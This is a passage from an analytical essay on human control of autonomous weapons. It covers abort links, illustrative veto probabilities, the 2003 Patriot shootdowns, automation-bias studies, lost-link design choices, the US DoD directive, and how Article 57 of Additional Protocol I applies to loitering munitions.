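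SAGE, the American air-defence network of the late 1950s, combined the reports of many radars and showed operators which defences could intercept an aircraft. At first the operators ordered the attack, but Work writes that SAGE could later send updates to the "shooters" without a person in between. He expects future weapons to share target information and coordinate their strikes by themselves after launch.

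CSIS goes further and treats the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike as itself a weapon system. If that is right, a message between two drones is internal to the weapon system, like a signal from a missile's seeker to its fins. The Geneva Chair's proposal to describe the components as "operating together" suggests the same reading. In an automatic UN transcript, one delegation welcomes this phrase because it found the earlier wording, "functionally integrated", ambiguous and potentially too broad.

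Giving a drone the location of a launcher is still different from changing what it may do. If the sighting lies inside the area the operator set at 8:00, the message only helps the drone find a launcher it was already allowed to strike. If the launcher is outside and the message moves the boundary, software has made a decision that belonged to the operator. Human Rights Watch (2026) urged states to keep the paragraph in the September draft that lets only a human change the target and mission parameters.

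New instructions may also have a human author in name only. Software may compile a list of new positions that an officer sends without opening. The log records a human author, as it does when an operator approves labels, but nobody has checked anything against newer information, so the time since the last human decision should not restart from zero.

### A link that nobody uses

An operator may have a working link for six hours and never send anything. Doing nothing cannot count as a new decision, just as it cannot for the officer who leaves a gun in automatic mode. The gap therefore has to be measured from launch unless the operator records a confirmation, including the time and the information it was based on.

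Failing to act on new information can be worse than not having it. If the operator in the invented mission had seen the 8:00 pictures and sent nothing, the drone would have kept searching a bank that the launchers had left, and anything it struck there would probably have been a look-alike.

Delegations in Geneva have debated a related question, whether human control must continue throughout a system's operation. One proposal would have had people "retain the capacity to give effect to that judgment throughout the operation" of the system. According to a United Nations transcript, one delegation objected that this seemed to require constant human control, which it said contradicts the notion of autonomy and is impossible in air defence, where threats arrive within seconds. In another transcript, Türkiye stated its view that the final report does not require constant direct control in every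 phase of use.

The air-defence objection holds for weapons that work in seconds, but it is much weaker for a drone that flies for six hours, because an operator has plenty of time to look at new images and send new instructions. The proposal may also require less than the objecting delegation feared. It would require the capacity to intervene, so an operator who has a working link but never uses it would seem to comply.

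According to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained*, the United States prefers a standard in which the amount of human judgement that suffices depends on the system, the mission and even the function within a single weapon. In March 2026 the US delegation proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead of "human control", and Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*, reports that many delegations found this too weak. A flexible standard could still be demanding for long missions if governments accepted that longer missions need more updates. But the US wording contains nothing about time, and a commander could believe in good faith that one decision at launch was enough.

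### Contact at intervals under water

An operator may be unable to send an update to an uncrewed submarine, because radio generally reaches the vessel only at or near the surface. Sound travels well under water, at about 1.5 kilometres a second, but a friendly ship has to be within range, and enemy sonar may detect the signal.

Suppose a submarine communicates with shore at 6:00 and 18:00 each day, and its orders allow it to torpedo any warship of a certain type in its patrol area. At 6:00 it reports what it has heard overnight. Staff study the report and at 9:00 decide to move the patrol area. The submarine receives the new area at 18:00 and sinks a ship there at 5:00 the next morning.

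The vessel's log would show an update 11 hours before the strike, but by then the human decision was already 9 hours old. At the time of the strike, the decision was 20 hours old and the submarine's report behind it was 23 hours old. A ship sailing at 15 knots covers about 550 kilometres in 20 hours, so the traffic that the staff had in mind at 9:00 could have been far away. The gap therefore has to be measured from the moment a person decides. Over a video link a decision arrives almost as soon as it is made, but when it arrives hours later, measuring from receipt can make an old decision look new.

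The delay also creates a risk that a continuous link avoids. If the submarine had struck a ship in its old area at 17:00, it would have followed an order that its commanders had replaced eight hours earlier, because the new order would not reach it until the next contact.

Navies can reduce the problem by telling others to keep away instead of updating the weapon. Work cites the American CAPTOR, an encapsulated torpedo mine from 1979 that listened only for submarines. He considers the risk of a wrong strike extremely low, partly because friendly submarines would know where the minefields were and avoid them. Warning others away works less well for a moving submarine, whose owners may know only roughly where it is between contacts.

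If the staff decided at 17:30 instead of 9:00, the gap before the 5:00 strike would also fall from 20 hours to 11 and a half, though the submarine's own report would still date from 6:00. For the staff to use a newer report, the submarine would have to send one at 18:00 and wait for an answer, which would keep it near the surface for longer.

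## Whether the power to abort counts as human intervention

Abort capability is the technical ability of a human, such as an operator with a working link, to stop a weapon or call off its strike after activation. People disagree about whether this ability keeps a human involved in the strike, partly because "supervision" can mean having the power to stop a weapon, watching it, or deciding to let a particular strike go ahead.

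Suppose the munition that matched a vehicle at 12:50 and dived a minute later had a video link and a stop button. An operator who is on the telephone to headquarters at 12:50 has the power to stop the strike but is not using it. An operator who has the video on screen while dealing with another munition is watching only in the sense that the duty roster lists them as doing so. An operator who looks at the vehicle, recognises a rocket launcher and leaves the button alone has decided to let the strike proceed. In all three cases, the log shows a working link and no stop signal.

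### Whether silence is a decision

On one view, the human decision continues until impact as long as someone can still abort the strike. Someone who could have stopped a strike but let it happen is responsible for it, and at 12:51 this person may know far more than the crew did at launch.

The opposing view is that an operator's silence is not a decision, because it has too many possible causes. The operator may have approved of the strike, failed to notice it, hesitated or lost the link. A weapon that only allows a veto strikes in all of these cases, while one that needs approval strikes only if the operator approves, even if both use the same screen and the same operator.

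The second view goes too far if it denies that the operator who examined the launcher made a decision. But nobody can tell from the log whether a silent operator examined the target, and an army has a reason to describe every silent operator as careful. A designer could add a button for recording "seen, no objection" and still let the weapon strike if nobody presses it. A press would then count as a recorded confirmation and restart the clock on the time between human decision and strike. Requiring a press before any strike would turn the veto into an approval.

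### How governments treat a stop button

The American directive classes a weapon with an override as autonomous, but the override can exempt it from review by senior officials. According to the Department of Defense, operator-supervised weapons can skip this review if they defend bases, vehicles or vessels against sudden or massed attacks and fire only at materiel. The same weapon without an override would need senior approval before formal development and again before fielding.

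The directive defines such a weapon by its design, which must let operators intervene and terminate engagements "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". It does not require anyone to be watching at a given moment. It also sets the standard by the amount of damage, so the operator may be able to stop a series of wrong shots but not the first.

Scharre and Horowitz counted at least 30 countries in 2015 that had defensive weapons with supervised autonomous modes, for attacks that leave a human too little time to respond. A supervisor who has no time to approve a shot usually has no time to veto it either. The supervisor can switch the weapon off after it starts behaving strangely, which is useful but is not a decision about each target.

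The ICRC's definition of activation leads to the same conclusion as the directive, because it depends on whether the system still requires human intervention, and a weapon with an unused stop button does not. In its 2021 position on autonomous weapons, the ICRC said states should impose limits on them, including supervision and timely deactivation, which assumes that a weapon with those features is still autonomous.

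Some governments have defined lethal autonomous weapons so narrowly that a working stop button would exclude a weapon from the category, even if no one ever used it. France told the CCW in 2016 that such weapons imply a "total absence of human supervision", with no link to the chain of command. China's 2018 position paper for the GGE listed "impossibility for termination" among their basic characteristics. Under either definition, a manufacturer could avoid rules on these weapons by adding a radio link and a stop button.

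France has since argued for a wide characterisation. The September 2026 wording from Geneva supports the broader reading, because its test is whether a weapon is capable of striking without human intervention, and in ordinary English being able to intervene is not the same as intervening.

### Three chances multiplied

A veto stops a wrong strike only if the link works, the operator notices the error and the order arrives in time. Suppose the link works with probability 0.9, the operator notices the error with probability 0.7 when the link works, and the order arrives in time with probability 0.8 once the operator has noticed. The veto would then stop about half of the wrong strikes (0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.504).

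Of every 1,000 wrong strikes, the operator stops 504. Another 100 go ahead because the link is down, 270 because the operator doesn't notice the error, and 126 because the abort order comes too late. The share stopped would rise from 50% to 56% with a perfect link, to 63% with perfect timing, and to 72% if the operator noticed every error. With these inputs, the army therefore gains most by improving what the operator sees and knows. To stop 90% of wrong strikes, the chances that the link works, that the operator notices and that the order arrives in time would each have to be about 0.97.

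The average also may not show where the veto fails. Suppose the veto stops 72% of wrong strikes over open ground, where the radio works well and vehicles are easy to see, but only 32% in towns. It stops 52% overall if wrong strikes are divided equally between the two, but 40% if four in five happen in towns because more objects there look like targets.

The time an operator has to abort a strike depends on the length and speed of the dive. A munition that starts its dive 1.5 kilometres from the target and flies at 100 metres a second arrives in 15 seconds. If the video and the abort order each take a second to travel, and the munition needs the last three seconds to pull away safely, the operator has ten seconds to look, understand and press the abort button.

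Now suppose the operator supervises four munitions and checks each screen for five seconds in turn. If recognising an error takes six seconds, the operator has to reach the right screen within four seconds of the start of the dive. The chance of this is 45%, made up of a 25% chance that the operator is already looking at that screen and a 20% chance that its turn comes within the four seconds. An alarm at the start of each dive would largely solve this problem, unless two munitions dive at once.

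Designers can also give operators more time to abort by making the munition wait a minute between matching a target and diving. The delay matters little against a parked vehicle, but a rocket launcher that is about to leave may escape, so armies will be tempted to shorten the wait for the targets they want most.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

American Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft during the invasion of Iraq. Patriot is a ground-based air-defence system whose computer classifies what its radar tracks and can recommend firing or fire automatically.

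On 23 March 2003 a battery in Kuwait destroyed a British Tornado returning to base and killed both of its crew. *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (British Ministry of Defence, 2004) reports that the battery's computer had classified the descending aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that attacks radars, using criteria that the board of inquiry considered too broad for the threat from Iraq. The aircraft also did not respond to the battery's electronic identification signal.

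The crew fired, so the machine did not act alone. They had about a minute to decide, four times as long as the dive described above, and the army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had a poor connection to people who knew the wider air picture. The board concluded that the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft if the crew had delayed firing, because its flight path was changing, so doing nothing would probably have saved it.

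A Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April and killed its pilot, after the system falsely reported a ballistic missile. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), an officer ordered the launchers to be made ready but did not order anyone to fire. The battery was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready. The officer was paying attention and had the power to prevent the shot, but did not realise that this order would release the missiles.

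In a third incident, on 24 March, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, and the pilot then fired an anti-radiation missile at the radar. No one was hurt.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed the whole campaign in *Patriot System Performance*. Patriot had engaged nine ballistic missiles, which the board judged a success. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same skies, so a crew was far more likely to see a friendly aircraft on its screen than an enemy missile. The board found that the system operated largely automatically and that its operators had learned to trust the software. It recommended giving operators more involvement and control.

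The inquiries do not give a value for the 0.7 in the calculation, because they examined errors that crews missed and there is no matching count of wrong classifications crews caught. They do show that a trained crew with a minute to think can accept a wrong label, and that more human control helps only if the crew has other information to check the label against.

### Rare errors and crowded screens

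Experiments on people who monitor machines help to explain why operators miss errors. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had volunteers perform a simulated flight task with or without a computer aid that was usually right. The group without the aid did better at monitoring. Volunteers with the aid missed events that it failed to flag, and followed its wrong advice when their training and other instruments that were always correct contradicted it. This over-reliance on a machine's output is called automation bias.

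Errors are also harder to spot when they are rare. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools in images that resembled airport X-rays. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. An operator who catches 93% of the errors in a drill with many errors might catch only 70% in the field. Using 70% instead of 93% in the calculation above lowers the share of wrong strikes stopped from 67% to 50%.

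Better targeting software could make the supervisor worse at catching its errors, though the total number of wrong strikes would still fall if the software improved enough. Airports reduce this problem by inserting false threats into the images that screeners see. An army could do the same in exercises, but inserting false errors during a real attack would be risky.

The number of weapons matters too. Mary Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain (2007), in *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles*, tested 42 US Navy personnel on a simulator in which one person redirected missiles in flight. Participants handled 8, 12 or 16 missiles, and their performance and awareness of the situation were significantly worse with 16. They were assigning missiles to new targets that the simulation gave them, which is a different task from noticing that a munition has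 selected a delivery van as its target, so the study does not show that one person can safely supervise 12 loitering munitions.

Companies are promoting the use of one operator for many weapons. Just Security quotes Anduril's description of its drones as "teams of low-cost autonomous systems under the command of a single human operator". The company markets the Altius drone as having an operator "on the loop", meaning someone who monitors and can intervene. Its chief executive, however, describes an operator who decides on each strike, a more demanding job that one person could do for fewer drones.

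Training may help, although the evidence is indirect. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) reports an aircraft-identification experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge tended to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among the most knowledgeable. The participants were members of the public answering a survey, so the result may not apply to soldiers under attack, but it is a reason to doubt that a short introductory course is enough.

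Stop Killer Robots' *Box IV* (2026), a statement to the GGE in Geneva by the campaign for a treaty on autonomous weapons, welcomed a paragraph in the draft rolling text on the need to prevent automation bias. The campaign also asked states to discuss at what points the bias would arise and how to prevent it. A general duty to prevent the bias means little until someone measures how often operators catch errors with a particular screen and workload.

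It is uncertain whether armies will collect such data. The Pentagon's directive requires weapons that go through senior review to have a monitoring regime before they are fielded. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a US Government Accountability Office survey of officials on ten military AI projects. Three did not know whether their projects would be continuously monitored after deployment. The survey covered tools other than weapons, and monitoring a programme differs from watching a strike. Without continuous monitoring, though, an army would struggle to learn, for instance, that its operators catch 40% of errors instead of 70%.

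### When the link fails

A veto needs a link, so designers have to decide what the weapon does without one. They can choose among several responses.

| Response to a lost link | What the weapon needs | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Continue to a target that a person chose | A seeker that can hold the target | Nobody can call off the strike |
| Continue searching and striking | A target profile and a search area | The gap keeps growing with no supervisor |
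| Keep flying but hold fire until the link returns | Fuel to wait | The target may leave |
| Return to base | Navigation without the link, and fuel for the trip | An armed munition has to land near its own troops |
| Self-destruct | A working fuze | Blast and debris fall on whatever is below |
| Disarm and crash | A reliable way to make the warhead safe | The wreck may still be dangerous, and the enemy may recover it |

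The last two are safest if the weapon can first fly to empty ground, so the crew has to choose a crash site before launch. Jamming may complicate this, because a jammer that cuts the radio link can operate alongside one that blocks or falsifies satellite navigation.

A designer also has to choose how long the link must be down before the weapon responds. Radio links often drop for a second or two, and a munition that aborted each time would be nearly useless. But if the delay is 20 seconds and the dive lasts 15, a munition that loses contact at the start of its dive will hit the target before it can respond.

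With the probabilities used above, making the munition break off whenever the link is down raises the share of wrong strikes stopped from 50% to 60%, but it also stops the 10% of correct strikes that would have been made without a link. Under heavy jamming, when the link works only 30% of the time, the veto alone stops 17% of wrong strikes. Adding the break-off rule raises this to 87% but also stops 70% of correct strikes.

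Jammers tend to stand near likely targets, so a weapon that aborts when it loses its radio link often fails where its owner wants to use it. This gives armies a strong incentive to let weapons continue without the link. The Just Security article describes the V2U, a Russian loitering munition that Ukrainian intelligence says was deployed in February 2025. It can reportedly operate where radio control is impossible and select and engage targets by itself. An operator could abort such a weapon's attack only until jamming cut the link.

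### What the American directive requires after lost communications

The 2012 version of the Department of Defense directive required semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms to be designed so that, with "degraded or lost communications", they could engage only targets that an authorised operator had already selected. A drone that lost its link could therefore finish an attack on a chosen tank, but could not start looking for other tanks.

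The 2023 version omits that sentence. It lists communications degradation and jamming among the causes of "failure" and requires designers to minimise the probability and consequences of failures. It adds that this does not mean reducing risk to the lowest possible level by never engaging targets. No provision specifically requires a weapon to stop when it loses contact.

Deleting the old rule may have changed less in practice than it appears to have, because the 2023 text indirectly keeps something similar. Under that text, a semi-autonomous weapon avoids senior review only if it has no mode in which it is "intended to function as an autonomous weapon system". A drone designed to hunt for targets by itself after losing its link seems to have such a mode, so it would need the review. This was also roughly true in 2012, when a weapon that did not meet the lost-communications condition could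 still go to senior officials for approval.

The new text still leaves more room for argument than the 2012 sentence did. A manufacturer could say that hunting for targets after a jam is an emergency fallback rather than an intended mode. The 2012 sentence would have ruled out that argument for any semi-autonomous drone seeking the ordinary approval route, because it addressed the situation directly.

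Neither version requires a weapon that is already autonomous to have a working link in order to strike. Both require it to stop or get more operator input when it reaches its intended limits, which covered only time in 2012 and now also cover area. If the link is lost, the weapon cannot get that input, so it must stop when it reaches those limits. Until then, a munition that loses contact ten minutes into a six-hour window can keep striking for the remaining 5 hours 50 minutes.

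Operator-supervised weapons are harder to fit into this scheme. They must be designed to let operators terminate engagements even during a failure, and the glossary counts the loss of communications as a possible failure. Read strictly, the directive requires these weapons to have either a backup link or an automatic stop, but it does not say so explicitly. The update ordered in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) would be a chance to restore a plain rule.

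### Whether automatic limits protect people better

Rules programmed into the weapon can provide some of the protection people expect from a supervisor. The weapon can abort when a time limit expires, when it reaches a boundary or when it has searched too long without finding a match. These rules work without a radio link, aren't affected by fatigue and take effect within a fraction of a second.

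The earlier search model allows a comparison, using the same illustrative figures and assuming no real targets are present. In this comparison, a supervised munition resumes its search after each abort.

| Search time | Chance of a wrong strike, no supervisor | Chance with a supervisor who stops half |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 9% | 4% |
| 1 hour | 16% | 9% |
| 6 hours | 66% | 41% |

The supervisor halves the expected number of wrong strikes, which gives the same protection as halving the search time. An unsupervised munition with a 30-minute limit is much safer than a supervised one that searches for six hours, so civilians are worse off if commanders accept the longer search because someone is watching.

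Automatic limits work better than a power to abort when the link is unreliable, the dive is short or the operator sees only what the weapon's own sensor shows. They also help when the main danger is old information, because a clock measures its age directly. But people choose the settings, so a commander can enter a limit of six hours, and a weapon that receives a false satellite position may enforce its boundary in the wrong place.

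A supervisor is better at recognising things the designers did not build into the software, such as a crew surrendering, children standing beside the launcher or medical markings on the vehicle. To do this, the supervisor needs a clear picture, enough time and few enough weapons to look at each one properly. Recognising such things also fits the legal duty to cancel or suspend an attack that turns out to be unlawful, since someone has to learn the new fact before acting on it.

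The power to abort is most dependable when the operator doesn't have to notice a particular mistake. Suppose the two sides agree on a ceasefire while a munition is still searching. The operator learns of the ceasefire from headquarters and has minutes or hours to order the munition home. If each attempt has a 0.9 chance of getting through and failures are independent, at least one of two attempts will get through 99% of the time. Under sustained jamming, failures are not independent and every attempt may fail, so the munition also needs a time limit.

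## When an attack begins in law and how long the launch assessment holds

An operator who learns that families have moved into a munition's search area may have a legal duty to call off the munition. The duty comes from Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The article sets out what attackers must do to spare civilians before and during an attack. The ICRC regards its rules as customary law, which also binds countries that never joined the protocol, such as the United States.

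### The duties in Article 57

People who plan or decide upon an attack have four main duties:

- They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. An object qualifies if it makes an effective contribution to military action and if destroying it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.
- They must not launch the attack if the civilian harm they expect would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. Lawyers call this the proportionality rule.
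- They must choose weapons and methods that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm, and warn civilians where circumstances permit. If several targets would give a similar advantage, they must pick the one that endangers civilians least.
- They must call off or halt an attack once they learn that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive.

"Feasible" means practically possible, given all the circumstances, including military ones. The duty to verify is therefore a duty of effort, and a crew that checks carefully but still hits a delivery van has not necessarily broken it. Sari recounts that the protocol's drafting conference rejected a version saying attackers "shall ensure" that their targets are military, because delegates thought it unrealistic.

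Governments disagree about how sure an attacker must be that a target is lawful. The United Kingdom treats a doubtful object as civilian only where the doubt is "substantial". Norway asks whether the target is more likely than not to be lawful, France and Spain require reasonable certainty, and the United States requires an honest belief that rests on more than speculation. The ICRC's commentary on the protocol says that even slight doubt calls for more information, a standard many lawyers consider unworkable in war.

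It can also be unclear who has these duties. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (SIPRI, 2021) records one view that they fall on the commander who authorises activation, and another that everyone in the chain of command who contributes to the decision shares them. The British military manual, which Sari quotes, extends them to anyone with discretion over how to carry out the attack, down to a single soldier.

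In the earlier case, a headquarters settled everything at 20:00, and a soldier with no such discretion pressed the button at 10:00 the next morning. Under the British test, the duties lay with the planners, whose information was 14 hours old at launch. The ICRC holds that attackers must keep collecting information up to the launch and, where feasible, during the attack. Someone with the authority to change the plan must therefore review it in the morning before launch.

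### Possible starting points for an attack

Article 49 of the protocol defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence". When a soldier fires a rifle, the decision, the pull of the trigger and the violence happen within a second or two, so there is no need to ask when the attack began. The munition launched at 10:00 dived into a vehicle at 12:51, almost three hours later, and the definition does not specify whether the attack began with the decision, the launch or the strike.

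Sari summarises the options SIPRI considered for when an attack begins. Under one approach, it begins when the weapon directly endangers a person or object. That could be when the system selects something to strike, when it identifies something as a possible target, or when someone activates it and it begins comparing sensor data with its stored profiles. Under another approach, the attack begins with the act that sets everything in motion, which makes activating the weapon similar to laying a mine.

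| Possible start of the attack | Time in the example | What happens then |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | 10:00 | The crew launches the munition |
| Start of the search | 10:40 | The software begins comparing objects with the profile |
| Identification | 12:50 | A vehicle matches the profile |
| Selection | Between 12:50 and 12:51 | The software commits to that vehicle |
| Release of force | 12:51 | The munition hits the vehicle |

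The ICRC holds that an attack begins when the weapon is activated. The legal scholar Diego Mauri, in a 2022 book that Sari cites, places the attack much later, arguing that a weapon system attacks "when it releases force" against a selected target.

Both sides use mines as an analogy. Mauri draws on the commentary to Article 49 on mine-laying, and the ICRC relies on the rules in Amended Protocol II that apply from the moment someone lays a mine. The analogy doesn't settle much, because governments had to write those rules specially for mines, and one could equally infer that laying a mine would not otherwise have counted as an attack.

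In a 2024 book on the lawful use of autonomous weapons, Jonathan Kwik attributes much of the dispute over their legality to different ideas of how much one "attack" includes. On the broadest reading, an attack is everything from launch to the last strike. On the narrowest, each firing is a separate attack, a reading that Kwik, as quoted by Sari, says essentially precludes autonomous systems. The ICRC falls in between, treating each engagement as a separate attack but dating all of them from activation.

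The narrow reading rules out autonomous weapons only if a person must also assess each attack as it happens, which nobody is there to do at 12:51. Someone who accepts the narrow reading can still accept some of these weapons if they allow the crew to assess strikes in advance or software to do part of the assessment.

When the attack begins also matters less for the crew's duties at 10:00 than the debate suggests. Article 57 binds people who plan an attack, so the crew must verify targets and weigh the expected harm to civilians before launch, even if the attack only begins at 12:51. Suppose families move into the search area at 11:30 and the operator finds out. On the ICRC's view, the operator must suspend an attack that is already under way. On Mauri's view, the attack has not begun, but the operator must still cancel the planned one, and attackers must take constant care to spare civilians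 throughout a military operation.

The main practical advantage of the ICRC's starting point for an attack is that it always links the attack to a person. If the attack begins only when force is released, an army could argue that nobody was deciding upon an attack at that moment, and that the crew at 10:00 had only sent a weapon to search the area.

### What the ICRC's starting point demands of a crew

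The ICRC holds that people must decide whether an attack is lawful and cannot hand this decision to a machine. An autonomous weapon needs no human involvement after activation, so people must make this decision before they activate it. The ICRC therefore requires users to make sure that "any and all possible strikes" will be lawful over the whole area and period in which the weapon is active, allowing for every relevant change they could reasonably foresee.

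The ICRC's rule is much stricter than requiring the average strike to be lawful. Suppose a munition could strike any of 100 equally likely places. A strike would hurt nobody at 95 of them and kill 20 people at each of the other five, which are around a market. The average is one death per strike, which a commander might accept to destroy a tank. Under the ICRC's rule, a strike at the market must itself be lawful. If it would not be, the crew must exclude the market from the search area.

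Proportionality is even harder to judge because the military advantage changes too. One example is the Harpy that a battery launched at 6:00 and that hit a radar at 13:40. The ICRC accepts that an army using such weapons against radars as part of a larger attack on an air-defence system may judge the advantage of each strike in light of the whole attack. If the purpose was to clear a path for bombers at 9:00, destroying the radar at 8:30 could save an aircraft and its crew, but destroying it at 13:40, with the bombers back at base, is worth considerably less. Civilian harm that was acceptable at 8:30 could be excessive at 13:40.

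The ICRC also applies its view of when an attack begins to the ban on indiscriminate attacks. In its example, activating a weapon against troop carriers would be an indiscriminate attack if civilian vehicles in the area "could reasonably be expected" to trigger strikes. Activating a weapon without knowing what else could trigger it would also be indiscriminate.

The ICRC does not put a number on "reasonably". In the earlier illustrative model, a munition that searches 180 square kilometres containing no real targets has a 9% chance of striking a look-alike, and one that searches 2,160 has a 66% chance. The second would surely fail the ICRC's test, but whether the first would is debatable.

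The ICRC dates the attack from activation partly because, in its view, only people may make legal assessments. If software may lawfully make some of them, this argument for the date fails, though the analogy with mines would still support it.

### A check that needs a particular object

Sari starts from the wording of the duty to verify, which concerns "the objectives to be attacked". He reads the phrase as the particular people or objects that will be hit, not the category they belong to.

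He supports this reading with decisions of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. In *Strugar*, which concerned the shelling of Dubrovnik's Old Town, the judges did not accept a bare claim that enemy forces might have been inside the walls. They looked for credible intelligence about the target and found none. In *Dragomir Milošević*, the appeal judges refused to infer that attacks were lawful from the kind of zone they took place in. By the same reasoning, a crew cannot make everything inside a search area a target by calling it a combat zone.

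The rest of the argument runs as follows:

1. Verification has four parts. An attacker gathers information, judges how reliable it is, decides whether the thing is a military objective in law, and confirms that the thing about to be hit is the one assessed. Sari calls the last part individuation.
2. The duty continues until the strike. In NATO practice, the confirmation comes right at the end, when operators identify the object in front of them.
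3. When a weapon selects its own target, there is no particular object for the crew to confirm at launch. At 10:00 the vehicle that the munition will hit may still be in a garage.
4. The crew therefore cannot complete the duty at activation, and the weapon has to perform the last part.
5. Other duties wait for the target as well. The crew cannot estimate who will be hurt, or which of several targets endangers civilians least, until it knows what and where the target is.

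Sari concludes that activation is the wrong moment for most of these duties. He argues that if people must do all of the verification, and the last part of it happens after their involvement ends, no autonomous weapon can ever be lawful. The ICRC does not hold that all autonomous weapons are unlawful, so Sari thinks it must drop the claim that software may never make a legal assessment.

He argues that the text of Article 57 does not forbid people to rely on software. Software can even apply the rule that an attacker must treat a doubtful object as civilian, by not striking when its confidence in a match is too low.

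SIPRI found governments divided on this point in 2021. In their papers, the United Kingdom, Russia, Australia and the United States treated it as largely a technical question whose answer depends on the type of target and how complicated the surroundings are. Switzerland and Venezuela, among others, held that the rules call for value judgements that software cannot make, so the user has to weigh proportionality before the attack. Both groups expected the user to foresee whether a weapon could have unlawful effects.

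Sari's argument has two significant problems. First, attackers only have to do everything feasible. If confirming the particular vehicle is impossible at 10:00, a crew that has done everything else could claim to have met the duty then. The ICRC has the best answer, which is that an army cannot use its choice of an autonomous weapon as an excuse for skipping a precaution that another weapon would have allowed. If the army also had a munition with a camera and an operator, confirming the vehicle was feasible. But this answer counts against every autonomous weapon whenever a suitable alternative is available.

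The other problem is the claim about doubt. A match score measures how closely an object resembles the stored profile. In the earlier search model, the chance that a new strike would be wrong rose from 6% at the start to 80% after two hours, because the real targets had probably gone, yet the software would have reported the same confidence at both times. To apply the rule on doubt, it would also have to account for how long it had searched without finding anything. Sari reasonably treats the right threshold as a question about how good the system is, but a fixed threshold would probably fail his own test on a long flight.

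### Two ways of dividing the work

How much of the duty passes to the weapon depends on its design and settings. Sari compares two configurations, one modelled on the Harpy and the other on the SPICE-250, a guided munition from the Israeli company Rafael.

Rafael announced in 2019 that the SPICE-250 could use deep learning to learn what a type of target looks like before a strike and then recognise it with its camera. In normal use, the pilot chooses the type of target and assigns each weapon a specific target during the flight. This use seems to fall outside the Geneva definition, since a person has chosen the target. Rafael lets customers set the policy on whether the weapon may strike something else when it can't find its assigned target, and has mentioned automatic selection of a second target as a possible upgrade.

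For comparison, Sari imagines a more independent version that a crew sends to search an area for mobile air-defence systems and self-propelled guns whose positions are unknown.

| Task | Modelled on the Harpy | Modelled on the SPICE-250 |
|---|---|---|
| Decide which kinds of object are lawful targets | People, before launch | People, before launch |
| Set how close a match must be | People, before launch | People, before launch, unless the software adjusts it |
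| Find and classify particular objects | Software compares radar signals with a library | Software compares camera images with learned features |
| Choose between several matches | Little or none | Software ranks them and divides the attack among them |
| Keep hold of the chosen target until the strike | Hardly needed, since it strikes on confirmation | Software tracks the target |

The Harpy does only a small share of the verification because it detects an air-defence radar's transmissions, and transmitting is part of the job that makes the radar a military objective. The imagined SPICE-250 instead relies on features that only tend to go with a military vehicle, such as the shape of a hull or a gun barrel. Its verification is only as reliable as that link, and a farmer's tractor could share some of those features.

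Sari also worries that learning could blur the line between applying people's definition of a target and rewriting it. Whether it does depends on when the learning stops. If the software learns before the strike and is frozen at release, people can test and approve the target profile. If it keeps adjusting the profile in flight, the crew no longer knows what it authorised. According to the ICRC, weapons that change in this way after activation may be indiscriminate by nature.

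The Harpy does better than the SPICE-250 on verification but worse on proportionality. It identifies radars well but has no camera, so it cannot detect a school bus parked next to one. The SPICE-250 has a sensor that could reveal people and buildings near the target, though its software would need to be designed to detect them.

Ranking targets by type can also conflict with Article 57, which requires attackers to choose the target that endangers civilians least when the military advantage is similar. A crew may tell a weapon to attack long-range radars before short-range ones, which sorts targets by military value. If the weapon finds two radars of the same type, one in a field and one beside a block of flats, they rank equally, and the weapon may strike the one beside the flats.

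### Three ways to comply after launch

Even if some duties become relevant only once a weapon has found its target, the people who launched it still have to comply with them. Sari gives them three options.

The army can return the assessment to a person. At 12:50 the munition would send a picture of the vehicle and its surroundings, and an operator would judge whether anyone nearby is in danger. This requires a communications link, and Sari expects it to slow the attack down. If the weapon has to wait for an answer before every strike, the army complies with the law by giving up the weapon's ability to strike without human intervention.

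As a compromise, the weapon could request human approval only when it detects buildings or people near the target, and so remain autonomous in open country.

The army can instead automate the assessment, though Sari notes near-universal agreement that current AI cannot weigh civilian harm against military advantage. Developers could store a simple limit before launch, such as no strike that would endanger more than one civilian. But this limit would reflect a commander's earlier judgement, and it would go out of date like any other launch decision. In the bomber example, a limit suited to 8:30 would be too permissive at 13:40.

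The remaining option is to make the weapon break off its attack whenever its sensors show that civilians might be harmed. This demands less of the software because it never has to weigh anything, but Sari warns that the weapon will strike much less often.

As a made-up example, suppose the weapon must not strike if any civilian object is within 100 metres of the target, and that civilian objects are scattered at random.

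| Place | Civilian objects per km² | Share of strikes the rule blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Open country | 0.5 | 2% |
| Scattered village | 50 | 79% |
| Town | 500 | Nearly 100% |

With these figures, the rule barely restricts the weapon in open country but effectively bans it from towns. Sari adds that harm to civilian objects is harder to avoid entirely than harm to civilians, because a shed or a power line is almost always nearby. An army that wants more strikes could ignore objects below a certain size, but it would then be deciding before launch which civilian property to disregard.

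The rule also depends on what the sensor can detect. A camera may show people in a street but not people in a cellar. The Harpy's radar seeker would show neither, so the crew of such a weapon can only apply the rule in advance, by drawing a search area that avoids inhabited places.

### Whether a loitering weapon can be assessed in advance

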